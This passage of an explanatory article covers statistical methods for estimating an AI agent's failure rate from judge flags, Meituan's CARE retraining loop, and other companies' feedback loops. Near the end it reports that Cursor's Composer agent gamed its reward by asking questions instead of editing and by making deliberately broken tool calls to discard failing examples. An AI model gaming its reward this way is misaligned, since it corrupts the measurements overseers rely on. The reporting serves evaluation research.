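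The shop could also ignore the evaluator and count the failures in the labelled sample, which gives 5% plus or minus 1.4 points. The correction doubles that margin of error. Lee and colleagues show that, when recall and specificity are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. At a failure rate of 5%, both must exceed about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, was accurate enough at any failure rate, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

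The variance grows quickly as J approaches zero, because the formula divides by J squared. With a J of 0.55, any noise in the flag rate is 1.8 times as large in the final estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but only 0.05 for judging whether code is correct, which makes the noise 20 times as large. At zero, the evaluator flags failures and sound conversations equally often and the formula gives no estimate, as with the gate that flagged nothing in Zhang and colleagues' study.

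Too few labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge's specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Using the same labels differently

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the evaluator's net error directly, without using recall or specificity. In the labelled sample, the evaluator flagged 7.75% of conversations and people found that 5% had failed, so the flag rate is 2.75 points too high. PPI subtracts those 2.75 points from the flag rate for all traffic. Because it doesn't divide by J, a weak evaluator doesn't make the estimate unstable.

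The error in the estimated failure rate depends only on the difference between the number of false positives and the number of false negatives. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on its labelled items, but these partly cancelled and shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. A nearly correct rate therefore doesn't help an operator choose conversations to train on, because many of the individual verdicts can still be wrong.

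An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator only to adjust them:

estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample has a lower flag rate than the full traffic, it probably has a lower failure rate too, so the formula adjusts the estimate upwards. The weight λ depends on how informative the flags are, and its best value in the example is about 0.37. If a different sample had 4.5% failures and a flag rate of 7.0%, which is 0.75 points below the rate for the full traffic, the estimate would be 4.5% + 0.37 × 0.75 points, or about 4.8%. If the evaluator is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the failure rate from the human count.

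Applied to the example, the variance formulas give these results, again assuming that the shop scores a very large amount of traffic:

| Method | Margin of error with 1,000 random labels | Labels needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| **Rogan–Gladen** | ±2.7 points | 7,250 |
| **PPI** | ±1.6 points | 2,560 |
| **Human labels alone** | ±1.4 points | 1,820 |
| **PPI++** | ±1.2 points | 1,460 |

Only PPI++ beats the human labels, and it saves about a fifth of the labelling.

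Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge better than chance, and that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using about 40 to 50 votes as labels. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

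Rogan–Gladen has an advantage, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, when the failure rate changes but recall and specificity do not. Suppose the shop reuses last month's labels, and a faulty tool doubles this month's failure rate to 10%, which raises the flag rate to 10.5%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 10%, but PPI still subtracts 2.75 points and gives 7.75%, and PPI++ gives about 6%. Rogan–Gladen can also use a labelled set that deliberately includes extra failures, as long as they are typical of the failures in live traffic.

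The advantage depends on recall and specificity staying the same, but Li and Fiedler found that they can change when the agent does. Adjusting PPI++ to work with another model's labels does not avoid this problem, because Fiedler shows that the adjustment turns it into Rogan–Gladen, with the same division by J. For a retrained agent, the safer choice is PPI++ with new labels from the new version. Even so, in Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8, and the interval did not contain the true value. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases.

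When labels are very scarce, Shen and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, while keeping recall and the false-alarm rate within a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. In their tests it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The models they evaluated were old and small, so the gains may differ for current agents.

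### Which conversations to label, and how many

Reviewers need to check a random sample of the conversations the evaluator did not flag, as well as flagged ones, because the flagged conversations alone give only a minimum failure rate. In the example, reviewers would confirm 30 failures among the 78 flags, which is 3% of all conversations. They would find the same 30 if the evaluator had missed 200 failures instead of 20. The 20 missed failures make up about 2.2% of the unflagged conversations.

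The two groups do not have to appear in their natural proportions, provided that the shop samples each one at random and weights the results:

failure rate = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × failure rate among unflagged conversations

With 1,000 labels, the best split is about 220 flagged and 780 unflagged conversations, which gives a margin of error of 1.1 points. That margin is slightly smaller than the one PPI++ gives on a simple random sample, and the flagged conversations can also supply failures for retraining. Reviewers should not see which group a conversation came from, since knowing the judge's verdict can sway them.

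For planning, it is simplest to ignore the evaluator and treat any saving from it as a bonus. The variance of a plain count gives:

labels needed ≈ 4 × true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ margin²

At a 5% failure rate, estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 475 labels. For rare failures, the number of failures in the sample matters more than the number of conversations. Estimating the rate to within half its value takes about 16 failures, or 320 conversations at a 5% failure rate and 1,600 at 1%. Estimating it to within a fifth takes about 100 failures, or 2,000 conversations at 5% and 10,000 at 1%. At the pace of *Counsel*'s reviewers, even 320 labels would take more than 100 hours.

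To find out whether retraining helped, Li recommends giving both versions the same randomly chosen tasks and having people or tests check both results. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is roughly:

tasks needed ≈ 7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the two failure rates, and D is the share of tasks on which exactly one version fails. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations retraining fixes 30 failures and introduces 5 new ones, so the failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. Then D is 3.5%, and the shop needs about 430 conversations, each with two results to check. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum for reliable statistics, but that advice is based on agents that failed much more often than the shop's, which would fail in about two of 40 conversations.

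Using a judge saves little of the labelling needed to compare two versions of an agent. In Li's example, the versions differ by 5 points and have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks. Detecting the difference takes 778 labelled tasks without a judge and 613 with a fairly informative one. Li therefore recommends using the judge mainly to decide which comparisons are worth labelling.

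## How does a flagged conversation become a new model version?

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues described in detail CARE, the loop that the delivery company Meituan uses to retrain a customer-service agent. The agent handles missing items, late deliveries, refunds and other problems with food orders in Hong Kong, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states. Meituan had been using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for this job and wanted to replace it with a cheaper model of its own, CARE-31B, which has 31 billion weights.

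Jiang and colleagues first built a working agent, V0, as the loop's starting point. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT to imitate GPT-5.4's past conversations, leaving out those with visible errors. In a simulated test, V0 handled 93% of cases correctly, up from 79% before training. But 6.42% of the same simulated conversations had confirmed failures, compared with 5.59% for the untrained model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. In their view, imitation taught V0 the company's procedures, but not how to avoid the errors that appear only when it acts on its own. Versions V1 to V5 each came from one round of the loop, which trains the model on the previous version's failures.

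### Inspection

While CARE-31B serves some of the live customers, a frontier model from outside the company inspects its conversations around the clock. CARE-31B never judges itself, because it would tend to approve its own mistakes. The inspection has four stages:

1. *Screening.* The inspecting model gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and points to the evidence. A low rating, a long chat or a request for a human can raise the score, but none of these counts as strong evidence by itself.
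2. *Admission.* Full analysis is expensive, so only some conversations go further. The system picks the ones with the strongest evidence, some with scores near the screening threshold, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones.
3. *Analysis.* A model writes a case record of what the customer wanted, what the agent did and promised, and which rule it broke. Every conclusion has to point to a place in the trace.
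4. *Review.* An independent reviewer checks the record against company policy and decides whether the conversation is bad, expected behaviour or inconclusive. A bad verdict becomes a confirmed failure only if the evidence is complete and the record identifies a single faulty turn.

The review includes borderline and low-scoring conversations because reviewed cases become examples for the screener. If only the most suspicious conversations were reviewed, the screener would never get examples of the kinds of failure it misses. Random samples of this kind could also be used to estimate recall, but Jiang and colleagues do not publish an estimate.

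The inspecting model does not see which model or version wrote a conversation, how earlier checks scored it, or which experiment it belongs to. This guards against the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, in which judges changed their scores when told who had written a text. The writing style is still visible, so a judge that gives higher scores to text like its own could still favour one model.

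Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show how the stages work. In one, a customer had cancelled an order because the courier was late and wanted the money back. The tool that identifies the order had returned nothing, and in that case company policy only allows the agent to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The conversation still looked like a failure, because the agent never stated the refund's status and showed an order card from the wrong merchant. The first review rejected the analysis of this conversation, and the second accepted a corrected version that classified the agent's behaviour as expected. The inspection took 26 minutes.

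In the other conversation, a customer had paid for desserts, but the order never went through. CARE-31B looked up a three-day-old order from a different merchant and reported that it had been delivered. When the customer objected, CARE-31B acknowledged the mistake, but the next order card still showed the old order. The customer confirmed that card and ended up with a human agent. CARE-31B never checked the right order. The inspection confirmed this as a failure after 18.5 minutes.

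### Attribution

It's not obvious that the model caused the failure with the desserts, because the tool had also returned the old order three times. CARE sorts confirmed failures by cause before any training:

| Cause | Typical evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The mistake recurs with the same instructions and working tools | The case can become training data |
| **Instructions** | The policy or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or contradictory | Staff rewrite it |
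| **Tools and surrounding software** | A call has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Engineers fix it |
| **Evaluator** | The evidence does not support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | The team recalibrates the evaluator and discards the verdict |
| **Infrastructure** | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Operators restore the service |

Only the model's own errors reach training. Otherwise the model would learn to work around faults in other parts of the system. For example, it might learn not to rely on a faulty order-lookup tool, and keep avoiding it after engineers had repaired it.

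Where possible, the system replays a failed conversation while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If the failure disappears when only the tools change, the tools are the likely cause. When the replays don't isolate a cause, the case keeps an "unknown" or "multiple causes" label.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the attribution is right, and results elsewhere suggest that the task is hard. The best results in *FALAT* (2026) for finding the step that caused an agent's failure were 46% on automatically generated systems and 29% on hand-built ones. In *DeFA* (2026), a simpler method that checks one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of 184 failed runs, and came within three steps in about 60%. Those runs involved several agents working together, which makes failures harder to trace than in a chat about a refund. In *TRAJDEBUG*, human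 annotators also agreed much more on customer-service runs than on coding runs, so CARE's accuracy may well be higher. But a wrong attribution would train the model to change a correct decision.

### Repair

The next step is to establish what the agent should have done. CARE finds the agent's first wrong decision and cuts the trace there. It discards the later turns because an agent that had acted correctly would never have reached them. The remaining trace contains exactly what the agent could see when it made the mistake.

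If a tool failed before the model did, the case goes to engineers even if the model made mistakes later. Jiang and colleagues reason that the later decisions rested on corrupted information. Applied strictly, this rule might exclude the kettle conversation, since the payment service timed out before the agent made its false promise. That would lose a useful example, because the error message was accurate and the agent ignored it.

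GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a replacement for the one wrong decision, changing as little as possible. The replacement has to use the tools that were available and follow the policy in force that day, even if the policy has changed since. It also can't use anything the agent learned later, because training would then reward the model for stating facts it couldn't have known. In one example, a status tool returned only that the courier had not picked up the order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The replacement may remove that claim, but it may not insert the true status from a later lookup.

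A separate verifier checks each repair on seven points, including whether the original error was the model's fault, whether the repair corrects that error and whether the repair follows the policy. A repair that fails any check is rejected. One that passes is an acceptable decision, but it might not have made the conversation end well.

Some failures recur many times with nearly identical repairs, so the team limits how many repairs it keeps for each. For the final version, it usually kept at most two for each repeated handover situation and five for each kind of formulaic comfort message. This left 280 repairs, while the set for V0 was about fifty times larger.

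Each repair keeps the policy that applied at the time in the model's input, so the training set mixes old and new policies. This is meant to teach the model to follow whichever policy it receives instead of memorising one. The approach is sensible, but the team has not yet tested whether it works.

### How self-distillation uses a repair

CARE trains with *on-policy self-distillation*, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced for mathematical problems. The method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives the trace up to the wrong decision and writes a new reply. The teacher receives the same trace plus the diagnosis and the verified repair.

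At each point in the student's reply, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of writing a separate reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's input never includes the repair, so the trained model has to make the better decision without it.

In simplified form, the loss at each token is:

loss = sum of q × ln(q ÷ p) over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens

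Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If the sum is negative, it counts as zero. CARE averages the loss over all the tokens the student wrote. The formula is a shortened version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the student in the kettle example has written "Your refund" and these are the probabilities for the next word (invented, and limited to three words):

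| Next word | Student (p) | Teacher (q) | q × ln(q ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **is** (as in "is on its way") | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| **failed** | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.03 |
| **may** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The loss is 1.73, and training reduces it mainly by making "failed" more likely. In a phrase like "thank you for your patience", the repair barely changes the teacher's probabilities, so the loss is close to zero and training leaves the student's wording mostly unchanged.

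Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both train on the same repaired text each time, including the parts where the model's own wording would have been fine. Self-distillation instead uses a new reply from the current model each time.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested why self-distillation might be gentler than supervised fine-tuning. On a tool-calling task, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% when it saw a worked example for each one. With the examples, its outputs still stayed closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned model's did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When they taught a model three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but lost them under fine-tuning.

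In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though only the teacher had been given a text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each reply during training suppressed this. CARE trains on every token, so its agent could pick up similar phrases.

Jiang and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning because they had no score that tracked customer satisfaction well enough. Most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be rating the courier or the food.

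### Three ways to train on the same repairs

To compare the methods, the team started from V4 each time and used the same repairs and the same training budget:

| Method | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| **V4 before training** | 95.2% | 4.11% |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | Collapsed before the test | – |
| **DPO** | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| **Self-distillation** | 94.1% | 1.97% |

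After fine-tuning, the model produced tool calls without stopping, and the team abandoned it after one trial case. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the model handed customers to a human in its first turn. It had the lowest failure rate in the table because it attempted so little, and an operator who looked only at confirmed failures would have chosen it.

Jiang and colleagues think 280 repairs are too few to train a whole model towards fixed texts, because nothing keeps its behaviour steady elsewhere. The same kind of fine-tuning had worked for V0 with far more data. DPO also rewards only the gap between two replies, which may have contributed. Both replies can become less likely while a third, such as an immediate handover, becomes more likely.

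Self-distillation changed two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped. The model trained on its own replies, and its targets came from its own probabilities instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's text. Other experiments separate the two changes by keeping the same informed teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on the teacher's saved outputs worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than self-distillation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less about a coding task and caused more forgetting than self-distillation did. Training on the model's own replies therefore seems to help in itself.

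A complete collapse is still surprising. When Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the settings for every method, fine-tuning usually performed worse than self-distillation but didn't break the model. In their test of new factual knowledge, for example, fine-tuning scored 80% and self-distillation scored 89%. Jiang and colleagues describe no attempt to stabilise fine-tuning or DPO, for instance by lowering the learning rate or mixing in some of V0's training data. Their results are good evidence that self-distillation can work with 280 repairs, but weak evidence that the other methods can't.

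Self-distillation can also fail over repeated rounds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, its maths score rose to 56% and then fell to 34% as training moved to the other subjects, and its tool-use score fell from 49% at the start to 10% at the end. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third subject. A model trained with reinforcement learning improved more slowly but kept its gains.

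In a separate test on maths alone, Wang and colleagues got better results by freezing the teacher for a while and then replacing it with the current student. CARE does something similar more slowly, using the previous version as a fixed teacher in each round. Its rounds also all concern the same job, which should reduce forgetting. But CARE tests only customer service under the current policy, so it could miss losses elsewhere. For example, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used harmless cues to produce weaker refusals of harmful requests, while maths and instruction-following scores held up. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not have this effect.

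### The promotion gate

Jiang and colleagues first test each candidate model on 559 simulated cases, which they generate from the current company policy and then freeze so that every candidate starts from the same situations. A language model plays the customer and is given only the information a real customer would have seen. A separate simulator stores the orders and payments, and changes them only when the agent makes a valid tool call or a scheduled event falls due.

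To pass a case, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing the policy forbids and leave the order in the right final state. In one case, an order is marked as delivered but the customer never received it. The simulated customer disputes the delivery only after hearing about the order's record, so an agent that never checks the record doesn't reach the difficult part of the case.

The inspection procedure then reviews the same simulated conversations for failures along the way, including poor service and language errors. The gate averages the two results:

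combined score = [% of cases passed + (100 − % with a confirmed failure)] ÷ 2

The candidate has to match or beat the deployed version's score. It then serves some live customers while GPT-5.4 serves the others, and a person decides whether to release it.

V5 passed fewer simulated cases than V4 (526 against 532), but it also had fewer conversations with confirmed failures (11 against 23), so its combined score was higher (96.07 against 95.53). Whether V5 was the better version depends on how serious the failures were. Failing a simulated case can mean a wrong refund or a forbidden action, while a confirmed failure can be a matter of tone. A veto on forbidden actions would stop a version that takes them from being chosen because it has fewer minor failures.

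### Results over five rounds

The last column of this table compares the share of customer ratings that were four or five stars with GPT-5.4's share over the same dates:

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed failure | Satisfaction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V0** | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| **V1** | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| **V2** | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| **V3** | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
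| **V4** | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| **V5** | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The confirmed-failure rate fell by 69% overall, from about 36 conversations to 11. That is more than chance would explain if the reviewers' standards stayed the same. Nearly all of the drop came in the first and last rounds, with little change between V1 and V4. The agent passed only about six more simulated cases, which could easily be chance.

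Neither V0's 6.42% nor GPT-5.4's 4.60% corresponds to a whole number of conversations out of 559. For V0, the closest count is 36, which would be 6.44%. The team may have left out some cases or averaged several runs, so the versions may not have been tested on exactly the same set.

V5 was also the best of four candidates, each trained with a different version of the loss. The team chose it using the same test that supplies its published score, which probably makes V5 look slightly better than it is. Choosing the best candidate can't explain most of the last round's improvement, because even the worst of the four had 16 conversations with confirmed failures, compared with V4's 23. However, Jiang and colleagues warn that reviewers handled the four candidates in separate batches and did not finalise them all in the same way.

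V1 scored better than V0 on both offline tests but worse on customer satisfaction. V0 trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.6 points (p = 0.03), and V1 trailed it by 8.0. The drop may be noise, because V1 served for only a week and few customers leave ratings. V1, V2 and V3 all trailed GPT-5.4, but the team still built the next version on each of them, so the online check can't have required a version to match GPT-5.4 at that stage.

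V5 was 1.7 points ahead of GPT-5.4 (p = 0.47), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points behind to 6 points ahead. "Parity" here means that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two models, so a small loss of satisfaction remains possible. The improvement from −4.6 to +1.7 is borderline statistically significant. V5's ratings were higher than GPT-5.4's for late deliveries and food quality but 3.3 points lower for refunds and compensation, though each group had few ratings.

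The savings are clearer. CARE-31B's median reply time was 28% shorter than GPT-5.4's, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%. The estimate includes the remaining GPT-5.4 calls, the chips that run CARE-31B and fixed machine costs. It excludes research, extra staff and, apparently, the cost of paying a frontier model to inspect conversations day and night.

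### How much did retraining contribute?

The same inspection procedure finds the failures that CARE-31B trains on and measures whether failures have become rarer. The team keeps the training and test conversations separate, which prevents the model from memorising test cases. This separation does not help with failures that the inspection can't recognise, because they never become training data or count against a new version.

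Suppose V0 fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations and the inspection detects 64 of these failures. Training removes 44 of the 64 but none of the other 36. The measured failure rate falls by 69%, from 6.4% to 2.0%, while the true rate falls by only 44%, from 10% to 5.6%. These numbers are invented, and how closely they match the real case is unknown because Jiang and colleagues have not reported the inspection's recall or checked its judgements against those of human reviewers in the languages the agent serves. They describe the confirmed-failure rate as a conservative lower bound. This is reasonable for a single version if the confirmed failures are genuine, but the fall in a lower bound can exaggerate the fall in the true rate.

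The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-5.4, whose failure rate was more than twice V5's. Meituan had trained CARE-31B for five rounds on the mistakes this inspection finds, and GPT-5.4 had no such training. On the simulated cases, where the result depends more on what happened to the order, GPT-5.4 was still 2.7 points ahead.

Engineers also fixed faults in the software around the model between versions, so some of the offline improvement may have come from those fixes. Both models received each fix at the same time, which makes the online comparison fairer. But the fixes could still help CARE-31B more than GPT-5.4, because the inspection covers only CARE-31B's live conversations and so sends engineers only the faults that CARE-31B ran into.

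CARE also depends on a stronger model than the one it trains. An outside frontier model finds and diagnoses the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the repairs given to the teacher. Jiang and colleagues say that CARE is self-improving only in the sense that CARE-31B supplies its own experience and acts as its own teacher. The results do not show that a model could improve this way without a more capable one correcting it. If the frontier model misinterprets a policy, the same error could affect the diagnosis, the repair and the final score.

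A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. The team could run both V0 and V5 in the current software on new simulated cases and have people review every conversation without knowing which version produced it. If the true difference is as large as the measured one, about 325 cases would be enough to detect it, even if the two versions never failed on the same case. Reviewing the resulting 650 conversations would take a little over 200 hours at the pace of *Counsel*'s reviewers.

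## What have other deployed loops measured?

Several companies besides Meituan have published results from loops that learn from live use. Most compared a new version with the old one on stored examples. Four also ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions at the same time. Some loops rely on a judge to flag outputs, while others rely on users or staff rejecting them.

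### A judge that filters staff feedback

Airbnb's support staff answer customers with the help of a language-model system that searches about 10,000 documents, ranks the results and drafts a reply. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 staff gave feedback while serving customers in the United States. For each case, they chose the better of two drafts, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which documents were relevant and listed any that were missing. Airbnb collected this feedback on more than 5,000 cases and used it to retrain the search, ranking and drafting models.

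In this loop, people raised the flags, and a judge filtered the resulting training examples. It checked for drafts that strayed from their instructions and for feedback that contradicted what the staff member did next, such as when someone preferred one draft but sent the other. The filter removed 14.3% of the training examples for search and ranking and 34.5% of those for drafting.

Zhao and colleagues compared the new system with the original and with a version trained on feedback from the company's older, offline process. They also trained on the new feedback with the judge's filter switched off and on:

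| Measure | Original | Older feedback | New feedback | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval recall** | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| **Retrieval precision** | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.394 | 0.402 |
| **Citation accuracy** | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| **Helpfulness** | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| **Correctness** | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

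Recall here is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 75 search results, and precision is the share of the top eight results that are relevant. Citation accuracy is the overlap between the documents the model cites and those a person cites.

The new system did best on every measure, but the test favoured it. The test cases were the most recent tenth of the new feedback, so their labels came from the same staff and tool as the new training data. The helpfulness figures came from two automatic scorers, each of which agreed with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time. The human comparisons are better evidence. People preferred the new system's replies in 60% of pairs and the original's in 33%, and the rate at which staff used the drafts rose by 4.5%. Zhao and colleagues do not say how they divided cases between the two systems or whether more customers got their problems solved.

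The last two columns are meant to isolate the judge's contribution. Filtering raised recall from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation accuracy from 0.112 to 0.131, while helpfulness and correctness barely changed. At the least, filtering removed a third of the drafting model's examples without making it less helpful.

However, three of the five "filter off" figures match the "older feedback" figures to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two systems trained on different data. If someone copied those figures across by mistake, the gains in recall and citation accuracy reflect the change in feedback, not the filter. The small differences are also doubtful. The main system and the "filter on" system scored 0.713 and 0.703 for helpfulness, although they appear to have been trained the same way. If two such training runs can differ by 0.010, a gain of 0.007 is weak evidence that the filter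 helped.

### Savings in speed and gains in quality

NVIDIA's loop started from 495 thumbs-down ratings. Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of them to the router and an estimated 16 to the step that rephrases a question before the search. They retrained only these two steps, so the loop addressed fewer than 10% of the ratings.

The small fine-tuned router only matched the 96% accuracy of the larger one it replaced, and its score may mainly show that it makes the same choices as the old router. Shukla and colleagues built their training and test data from 729 "original" examples and 32 corrections. Employees had also given exactly 729 thumbs-up ratings, so the original examples are probably questions on which a satisfied user had accepted the old router's choice. If so, the old router was right on all 729 by construction, and 729 out of 761 is 96%. Shukla and colleagues do give one example of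 a complaint the new router fixed, a question about vacation days in Canada that the old router had sent to the component for public holidays.

The rephrasing model improved from 73.8% to 77.5% on 500 synthetic test questions. Shukla and colleagues took these from a set of 5,000 that a larger model had generated from four real examples. Chance could explain a 3.7-point gain on 500 questions. Even if the gain is real, the test was easier than questions from real employees would be, because the same model generated the training and test questions.

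The savings are more certain, since measuring a delay doesn't require a judge. The rephrasing step became 0.8 seconds faster, and the router sped up by a smaller amount. An employee would hardly notice, because a full answer took about 12 seconds, but the smaller models are much cheaper to run. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether thumbs-down ratings became less common afterwards.

T-Tech's customer-support system produced a larger saving in a test with live customers. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on records of what human operators clicked and wrote. The model proposes the next step, and the operator accepts or corrects it. A second model, the critic, learns from those decisions which steps the system can take without the operator's approval.

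In a one-week randomised test with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators spent an average of 227 seconds per customer when they did everything themselves and 139 seconds with the system, a drop of 39%. Reviewers who did not know which system had handled a chat found no significant difference in correctness. The time saving is therefore well supported, but Borovkov and colleagues do not publish the correctness scores, so a small loss of quality remains possible. The test compared the system with people working alone, so it measures the value of automation but not how much each round of retraining added.

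### User behaviour instead of a judge

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains the agent on users' reactions. The software turns what users do after each response into a reward, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. If the new version passes a set of automated tests, Cursor deploys it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

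In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent's delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error, so chance is hard to rule out. The shorter delay could also have made users less dissatisfied. The share of edits kept would also rise if the agent avoided difficult edits, which Composer had learned to do during training.

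That was one of two ways in which Composer gamed the reward:

- Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so an agent that asked a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit could not be penalised for bad code. The agent asked more and edited less. Engineers noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward so that this no longer paid off.
- The training process discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call, which removed the example and with it the penalty. Engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

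Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because a user who wants working code will not be satisfied with a high score. They add the condition that the reward must capture what users want. In both cases it did not, because of how the software converted behaviour into a score. Engineers noticed the clarifying-question problem while monitoring the edit rate.

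User signals are also noisy. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 suggestions that T-Tech's operators had rejected over four days. They sorted the rejections into seven groups, had people review 100 from each, and estimated from these samples that only 43.2% were the model's errors. Another 37.2% were acceptable suggestions, which an operator might have rejected to soften the wording, add an emoji or make an optional check first. A further 6.9% failed because of something outside the model's control, such as a photo it could not access, and 12.7% fitted no clear category. Rejections therefore flagged errors more reliably than NVIDIA's routing judge, which was right in 23% of its verdicts, but a loop that trained on every rejection would still learn operators' personal habits.

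How a loop uses the noisy signal matters a lot. When Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 operator corrections to the fine-tuning data, the model's accuracy on a separate set of rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%. They then tried preference optimisation on the same kind of feedback, treating the operator's action as better than the model's. Accuracy fell by 6 points with direct preference optimisation and by 7 with a related method.

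A correction is still a usable example even if the original suggestion was fine, but preference training also teaches the model to avoid the original, which probably explains part of the difference. Borovkov and colleagues also suspect that the model learned to favour the tool that appeared most often in the corrections. They did not test these explanations separately.

People can sincerely prefer replies for the wrong qualities. When Airbnb trained its drafting model on the replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it trained only on preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citation accuracy rose to 0.137. Usage therefore seems to be a useful check on stated preferences.

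None of these signals would have caught the false promise in the kettle example, because the customer was happy at the time. User behaviour is a better signal for code, where a programmer often finds out within minutes whether an edit works.

### Randomised tests of judge-trained models

A judge's scores are weak evidence that a new version of an agent is better than the old one. In eight of 60 such comparisons in Li's tests of coding agents, the scores indicated an upgrade that automated tests could not establish. GitHub and Meta have published stronger evidence. Both companies trained models with help from a judge or a similar scorer, then tested them on randomly assigned users.

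GitHub Copilot suggests a programmer's next edit inline as they type. Each suggestion is a single response, so the model isn't an agent, but its training loop has the same parts as an agent's. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) used a frontier model as a judge to filter the training data against 14 criteria, such as whether an edit is correct and necessary. The same judge contributed to the pass-or-fail reward in reinforcement learning. A judge also scored several of the offline tests.

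The aim was to replace three specialised models with one. The first stage merged two of them. In a randomised test, the merged model wrote 59% less text per response and displayed suggestions 7% sooner, with no significant change in how many suggestions programmers accepted or dismissed. The second stage added code completion, and the new model did well in offline tests. In one test that runs the completed code, it passed 82.3% of multi-line tasks, compared with 75.9% for the merged model.

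GitHub then compared the new model with the system in use, which paired the merged model with a separate completion model. It ran one experiment with the new model alone and another with four changes to the editor software as well:

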